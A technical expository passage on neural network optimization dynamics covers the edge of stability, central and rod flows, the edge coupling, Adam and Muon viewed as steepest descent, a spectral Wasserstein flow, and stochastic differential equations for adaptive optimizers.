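Neural networks routinely reach this oscillating regime, even when every step uses the full dataset and so has no minibatch noise. In a quadratic bowl of curvature h, gradient descent with step size η diverges if h exceeds 2/η. But neural network training can succeed even when the sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss, doesn't stay below this threshold.

In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and four co-authors found that it often doesn't. As a network trains, its sharpness tends to rise until it passes 2/η, and then hovers there. Nobody has yet explained the initial rise. Cohen and colleagues show a typical run, in which a vision transformer learned part of CIFAR-10 with η = 0.01, so the threshold was 200:

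1. The sharpness reached 200 at around step 2,900.
2. The weights began to bounce across the steepest direction, further each time, until the loss started to rise.
3. The sharpness then fell below 200, and the oscillations died down.
4. The sharpness rose again, and the cycle repeated.

The loss kept falling over the long run despite its short-term rises. By about step 3,600, a second direction had also reached the threshold, and the weights were oscillating in both.

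Damian, Nichani and Lee explained the drop in sharpness in 2023. Suppose the weights are displaced by a distance x from a central point θ, along the steepest direction u. If S is the sharpness, the gradient at the displaced point is approximately

∇L(θ) + xSu + (x²/2)∇S(θ)

The middle term pushes the weights back across the valley, and its sign alternates as they bounce. The last term always has the same sign because it contains x². Each step therefore also moves the weights towards lower sharpness, by an amount that grows with the square of the oscillation's size.

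A loss with three weights shows how this works:

L = yx²/2 − 0.02y − 0.05z

Here x is the position across a valley, and y is the valley's curvature. This loss has no minimum, so it can only represent a stretch of training. Gradient flow settles at x = 0, while y rises at 0.02 per unit of intrinsic time and z at 0.05. Gradient descent with η = 0.1 behaves the same way until y reaches 20. Beyond that, x changes sign at each step and its magnitude grows. But y changes at the rate 0.02 − x²/2, so the oscillation slows the rise in curvature and can reverse it. At balance, x alternates between 0.2 and −0.2 and y stays at 20.

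### Central flow

Following every bounce in a real network is hard, especially when several directions oscillate at once. Cohen and colleagues instead follow the average position of the weights over a short period. The alternating term averages to zero, which leaves

dθ/ds = −∇L(θ) − (σ²/2)∇S(θ)

where θ is now the average position and σ² is the average of x². This is the central flow for one oscillating direction. To find σ², they require that the sharpness stay at 2/η, as it does in experiments. The only value that achieves this is

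σ² = 2⟨∇S, −∇L⟩ / |∇S|²

provided gradient flow alone would raise the sharpness. If gradient flow would lower it, the oscillation stops and the central flow becomes ordinary gradient flow again.

In the three-weight example, σ² is 0.04, which matches an oscillation between 0.2 and −0.2. The central flow keeps y at 20 while z continues to rise at 0.05.

Substituting σ² into the equation removes only the part of −∇L that would increase the sharpness. The central flow is therefore gradient flow confined to the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η, and it moves along the region's boundary when it gets there.

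If several directions oscillate, a covariance matrix Σ replaces σ². Three conditions restrict it:

- Σ has no negative eigenvalues, since it is a covariance.
- No curvature exceeds 2/η.
- Σ is zero in every direction whose curvature is below 2/η.

These conditions still allow many matrices. The flow selects one by requiring that the conditions continue to hold as the weights move.

The derivation is heuristic, so the evidence for the central flow comes from experiments. In the vision transformer, the central flow stayed close to gradient descent, while gradient flow drifted far away. The formula for σ² also predicted the measured variance of the oscillations. For a short time after the sharpness reached the threshold, gradient flow was more accurate than the central flow, because the central flow starts reducing the sharpness immediately, whereas real oscillations need time to grow.

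The central flow also explains how training can make progress while the loss goes up and down. The loss at the average position falls steadily, and the oscillation adds a fluctuating amount to it. In the three-weight example, the oscillation adds 0.4. The loss at the average position falls by 0.0025 per unit of intrinsic time, compared with 0.0029 under gradient flow, which can also increase y.

### Rod flow and the edge coupling

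Rod flow keeps more detail by representing two consecutive weight vectors as the ends of a rod. It follows the rod's midpoint, m, and the vector from the midpoint to one end, δ. The original version, from February 2026, could follow gradient descent at the edge of stability but not the transition into it.

In November 2026, Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, fixed this problem and derived both flows from one function. For two weight vectors w and w′, the edge coupling, which Litman introduced earlier that year, is

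A(w, w′) = L(w) + L(w′) − |w − w′|²/(2η)

Setting its derivative with respect to w to zero gives w′ = w − η∇L(w), so w′ is one gradient descent step away from w. Setting the derivative with respect to w′ to zero gives the same relation with w and w′ swapped. At a critical point (w, w′), gradient descent started from w therefore either stays there or alternates between w and w′ forever.

Written in terms of the rod, half the edge coupling is

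Ψ(m, δ) = ½[L(m + δ) + L(m − δ)] − |δ|²/η

The new rod flow moves m downhill on Ψ and δ uphill:

dm/ds = −∂Ψ/∂m and dδ/ds = ∂Ψ/∂δ

In the three-weight example, with m at the bottom of the valley and the rod lying across it, Ψ is (y − 20)δ²/2 − 0.02y − 0.05z. The equations become

dy/ds = 0.02 − δ²/2 and dδ/ds = (y − 20)δ

When the curvature is above 20, the rod grows. A longer rod lowers the curvature, and once the curvature falls below 20, the rod shrinks. Small departures from the balance at y = 20 and δ = 0.2 repeat about every 31 units of intrinsic time, or 314 steps.

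This example has the three time scales that Raphaël Berthier identified in 2026 in another derivation of the central flow. The weights switch sides of the valley at every step, the curvature and the size of the oscillation rise and fall in cycles of hundreds of steps, and the weights drift along the valley even more slowly. Rod flow averages only over the switching. The central flow also averages over the cycles, so it has no equation for how the oscillation grows and shrinks. In Regis and Chewi's derivation, Σ becomes a Lagrange multiplier, the force needed to keep the flow inside the allowed region.

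They checked this relationship in a small network with two directions at the threshold. The rod points in one direction at a time but swings between the two. They averaged its covariance over increasingly long periods and measured the average's distance from Σ, scaled so that a value near 1 means the matrices are very different. The distance fell from 0.69 for a single step to 0.06 for 250 steps.

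Regis and Chewi also had to impose a minimum on δ so that rod flow would begin to oscillate at the right time. Before the sharpness reaches 2/η, the oscillating part of each step shrinks exponentially. In actual training it stops shrinking at around 10⁻⁸ because the computer rounds the stored weights. Rod flow has no rounding error, so without the minimum, δ shrinks much further and then takes too long to grow back.

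### How closely the flows track training

Regis and Chewi tested the flows on three small networks, each trained with a squared error on the same 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using all of them at every step. They started the flows from the actual weights 1,000 steps before the sharpness reached its threshold and ran them until 3,000 steps after it (500 and 1,500 steps for the vision transformer). They compared these flows with the plain flow, the usual continuous-time limit of each optimizer.

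| Network | Weights | Gradient descent | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 156,710 | Rod flow 3–4 times closer than the next-best flow | 20–30 times closer than the plain flow |
| Convolutional | 30,634 | Rod flow 3–4 times closer than the next-best flow | About 6 times closer than the plain flow |
| Vision transformer | 153,322 | Central flow slightly closer than rod flow | 20–30 times closer than the plain flow |

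For gradient descent, both flows stayed more than ten times closer to the average position of the weights than gradient flow did. In a longer run of the fully connected network, the tracking error grew about tenfold when a second direction reached the threshold and about twofold when a third did, though both flows remained far more accurate than gradient flow.

Because Adam rescales the gradient of each weight, its threshold applies to the curvature after this rescaling. Momentum, the running average of past gradients, raises the threshold from 2/η to

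2(1 + β)/(η(1 − β))

where β is the fraction of the average that Adam keeps at each step. For the common setting β = 0.9, this is 38/η. Regis and Chewi derived rod and central flows for Adam by including the momentum in the edge coupling. The rescaled sharpness of all three networks hovered near 38/η, as predicted, and central flow was only 10–40% less accurate than rod flow. For AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights at each step, both flows again stayed closer to training than the plain flow did, and the rescaled sharpness settled at the right level.

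This is strong evidence that the flows describe full-batch training of small networks over a few thousand steps. There is no proof that they track such training, and simulating them takes more computation than running the optimizer. The simulations also start from real weights shortly before the transition, so the tests don't measure how errors would build up over a full training run.

Much less is known about training with minibatches. Researchers have observed a similar regime there, which Andreyev and Beneventano named the edge of stochastic stability in 2024, but neither flow has a minibatch version yet. The SDE approximation does not fill this gap, because as the batch grows to include the whole dataset, the noise disappears and the SDE reduces to gradient flow, which fails at the edge of stability.

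### Which objective still falls

With a constant learning rate η, the central flow for gradient descent satisfies a version of the fixed-objective claim. The objective equals the loss where the sharpness is at most 2/η and is infinite elsewhere. Since separate runs don't interact, their distribution lowers the average loss as steeply as it can while staying in the region where the objective is finite.

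However, the objective now depends on the learning rate. Doubling η from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers the limit on sharpness from 200 to 100, which excludes some weight vectors the old objective allowed. The penalty (η/4)|∇L|² in the corrected flow also depends on η. A learning-rate schedule is therefore external driving even without noise, whereas in gradient flow it changes only the speed.

The claim also applies only to average positions. In rod flow, the three-weight example can return to the same y and δ after each cycle while z drifts steadily. No fixed function of y and δ could fall throughout such a cycle, since it would return to its starting value. Within a cycle, y and δ follow a mixture of descent and ascent, so descent on a fixed objective appears only after averaging over the cycles.

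The claim is even weaker for Adam. The boundary of the allowed region depends on Adam's running average of squared gradients, so it can move even when the learning rate is constant. Momentum also carries the weights in directions that no longer reduce the loss, as a rolling ball can climb the far side of a valley. The joint distribution over weights and running averages still moves by transport, but the loss need not fall along the path.

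### Steepest descent under another distance

Adam and Muon also differ from gradient descent in how they choose a direction. Muon, an optimizer now widely used to train large language models, treats a layer's weights as a matrix and can be understood as steepest descent with a different measure of how large a step is.

Let G be the gradient with respect to such a matrix. Steepest descent chooses the step that reduces the loss most for a given size:

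| Size of a step | Direction of steepest descent | Idealised optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of the sum of squared changes | −G | Gradient descent |
| Largest change in any single weight | −sign(G) | Adam |
| Largest singular value | −UVᵀ | Muon |

The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches space in its main directions. The decomposition G = UDVᵀ of the gradient G collects them in the diagonal matrix D, while U and V contain the directions. Muon discards D. If G has singular values 3 and 0.1, gradient descent moves 30 times as far in one direction as in the other, while Muon moves equally far in both.

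*Muon Learns Facts Better* (Li, Di and colleagues, 2026) explains how these idealisations arise. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. If the learning rate goes to zero while these averages cover a fixed number of steps, all the gradients in them become nearly equal, and the ratio approaches 1 or −1 for each weight. The same limit removes Muon's momentum and the oscillations at the edge of stability, so these idealised flows show only the effect of the new direction.

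Sign descent depends on the choice of coordinates. With a gradient of (1, 0.01), it changes both weights by the same amount. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the gradient's components become about 0.71 and −0.70, and sign descent in the new coordinates changes only the first of the original weights. Neither gradient flow nor the idealised Muon flow depends on such a rotation.

The choice of optimizer can change what a network learns first. Li, Di and colleagues study a simplified attention layer that learns facts such as the capital of France. Each fact combines a subject (France) with a relation (capital). When there are more subjects than relations, gradient flow learns the relations first, so for a while the model may name the capital of the wrong country. Ignoring logarithmic factors, learning the subjects takes √(number of subjects/number of relations) times as long as learning the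 relations. With 64 subjects and 16 relations, the measured ratio was about 2 under gradient flow and close to 1 under the Muon flow. Under sign descent, the result depended on the vectors that represented the words. Some choices of vectors produced no delay, some produced a long one, and some reversed the order.

The Muon flow also slows down less near the end of training. Under gradient flow, the error falls only slightly faster than 1/s, because the gradient shrinks as the model becomes confident, while under the Muon flow it falls exponentially in a power of s. These results assume that subjects and relations start with equal weights and that training uses the exact expected loss. Learning everything at the same rate isn't always better. The paper cites experiments by Dragutinović and colleagues in which a simplified Muon made it harder for the network to find structure shared between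 tasks, or encouraged it to use misleading features.

### Peyré's spectral Wasserstein flow

If the optimizer measures steps differently, the distance between neuron distributions must change too. Peyré (2026), in *Muon Dynamics as a Spectral Wasserstein Flow*, works out the distance that goes with Muon. As with W2, we match each bit of mass in ρ₀ with a destination in ρ₁. But instead of minimising the average squared displacement, we minimise the largest average squared displacement in any single direction:

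W(ρ₀, ρ₁)² = min λ_max(E[(Y − X)(Y − X)ᵀ])

Here X has distribution ρ₀, Y has distribution ρ₁, and λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. Replacing λ_max with the sum of the eigenvalues gives back W2.

Under this spectral Wasserstein distance, moving neurons in many directions counts no more than moving them in one. For example, increasing the standard deviation of a round Gaussian cloud of neurons in 40 dimensions from 1 to 2 moves them by a mean squared distance of 1 in each direction, so the squared W2 distance is 40 but the squared spectral distance is only 1.

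Let F be the loss as a function of the neuron distribution ρ, and let g = ∇(δF/δρ). Under the ordinary Wasserstein gradient flow, a neuron moves with velocity −g. Under the Muon version it moves with velocity

v = −tr(Q^(1/2)) Q^(−1/2) g, with Q = ∫ ggᵀ dρ

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and Q^(−1/2) ignores directions in which g is always zero. Q records how strongly the loss pushes the neurons in each direction. Multiplying by Q^(−1/2) evens out these pushes, so the average squared speed is the same in every direction in which the neurons move. The factor tr(Q^(1/2)) affects only how fast they follow the path. Muon's usual update omits it, so the two versions follow the same path at different speeds.

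In the linear network that learns to reproduce its input, the new distance changes which quantity stays constant during training. Let σ₁ be the standard deviation of the network's neurons along the diagonal where the input and output weights are equal, and σ₂ the standard deviation perpendicular to it. Both start at 1. Ordinary gradient flow keeps the product σ₁σ₂ at 1. Under Peyré's velocity, σ₁ grows exactly as fast as σ₂ shrinks, so their sum stays at 2.

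| | Ordinary flow | Muon flow |
|---|---|---|
| Final variance along the diagonal | 2.41 | 2.25 |
| Final variance perpendicular to it | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Squared W2 distance from the start | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Squared spectral distance from the start | 0.31 | 0.25 |

Both networks end up computing the same function, but with different neuron distributions. Each flow ends closer to the start than the other does when we measure with its own distance.

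As with ordinary gradient flow, the continuity equation is exact for a finite number of neurons. As long as no two neurons coincide, their positions follow the idealised Muon flow if and only if their distribution satisfies the continuity equation with velocity v.

Peyré proves that the distribution follows steepest descent in the new distance, assuming that its path exists, that the velocity varies smoothly enough, and that the loss changes almost linearly when the neurons move a little. The theorem doesn't automatically cover ReLU networks, whose activation has a kink, or moments when Q loses or gains a direction. Peyré doesn't prove that solutions exist for all time, or that large finite networks approach the infinite-width solution.

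The gradient claim therefore holds only in a modified form. The neurons' motion still lowers the same objective F, but their velocity is no longer minus the gradient of the first variation. Multiplying a gradient field by a matrix such as Q^(−1/2) usually produces a field that is not a gradient.

Practical Muon differs from this flow in several ways. It approximates UVᵀ with a few matrix multiplications and treats each weight matrix separately. Peyré's framework can accommodate both. Muon also uses momentum, which is harder to include because the neurons' future motion then depends on their past gradients as well as their positions, so the distribution of positions alone no longer follows a gradient flow.

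Minibatch noise causes a more basic problem, since averaging normalised gradients gives a different result from normalising the average gradient. For a single weight, suppose the minibatch gradient is 3 with probability 0.4 and −1 with probability 0.6. The average gradient is 0.6, so the weight should decrease. But the average sign is −0.2, so sign descent without momentum increases the weight on average. Muon does the same here, because its update for a single weight is also the sign.

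Peyré's experiments with two-layer ReLU networks and attention layers show that the two distances lead to visibly different paths. They don't show which method is faster, because the time scales of the two flows were not matched. Finite steps matter here too, since Islamov and colleagues found in 2026 that gradient descent with other measures of step size also operates at an edge of stability. Regis and Chewi have not yet extended their flows to optimizers outside the Adam family.

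### Stochastic equations for Adam

Sign descent leaves out the noise and memory in Adam's running averages. *Effective Continuous Equations for Adaptive SGD* (Callisti, Romito and Triggiano, 2025) keeps both. It studies how the running averages in Adam and the simpler RMSprop, which has no momentum, behave as the learning rate η goes to zero.

For an average to keep its effect in the limit, it must forget old gradients more slowly as η shrinks. They find a family of ways to do this and concentrate on the two extremes:

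| | Ballistic limit | Batch-equivalent limit |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the average replaced at each step | Proportional to η | Proportional to η² |
| Batch size | Fixed | Proportional to η² |
| Noise in the first-order equation | None | Present |
| What the average of squared gradients follows | Squared true gradient plus noise variance | Noise variance only |

The batch-equivalent limit agrees with the square-root scaling rule and with the equations Malladi and colleagues had already derived. Taken literally, it would eventually require batches of less than one example, so it is best seen as a way to keep the noise at a realistic strength while the steps shrink.

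The main new result concerns more accurate, second-order equations, whose error shrinks with the square of the time step. In these equations, the average of squared gradients has its own noise, independent of the noise that moves the weights, even though both come from the same minibatches. To see why, suppose ξ is a symmetric random error with mean 0 and variance 1. The weights respond to ξ, while the average responds to ξ² − 1. These are uncorrelated because errors of equal size and opposite sign are equally likely and have the same square. Added up over many small steps, they behave like two independent Brownian motions.

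The second-order equations rest on strong assumptions. The proof for RMSprop requires the noise covariance to be invertible, which Callisti and colleagues acknowledge is false for networks with more weights than training examples. The equations can also make the average of squared gradients negative, which never happens in the real algorithm, though this becomes less likely as η shrinks. In the main tests, which used RMSprop on a synthetic quadratic loss with six weights, the error fell at about the predicted rate. These tests don't show whether the equations describe a neural network at ordinary learning rates.
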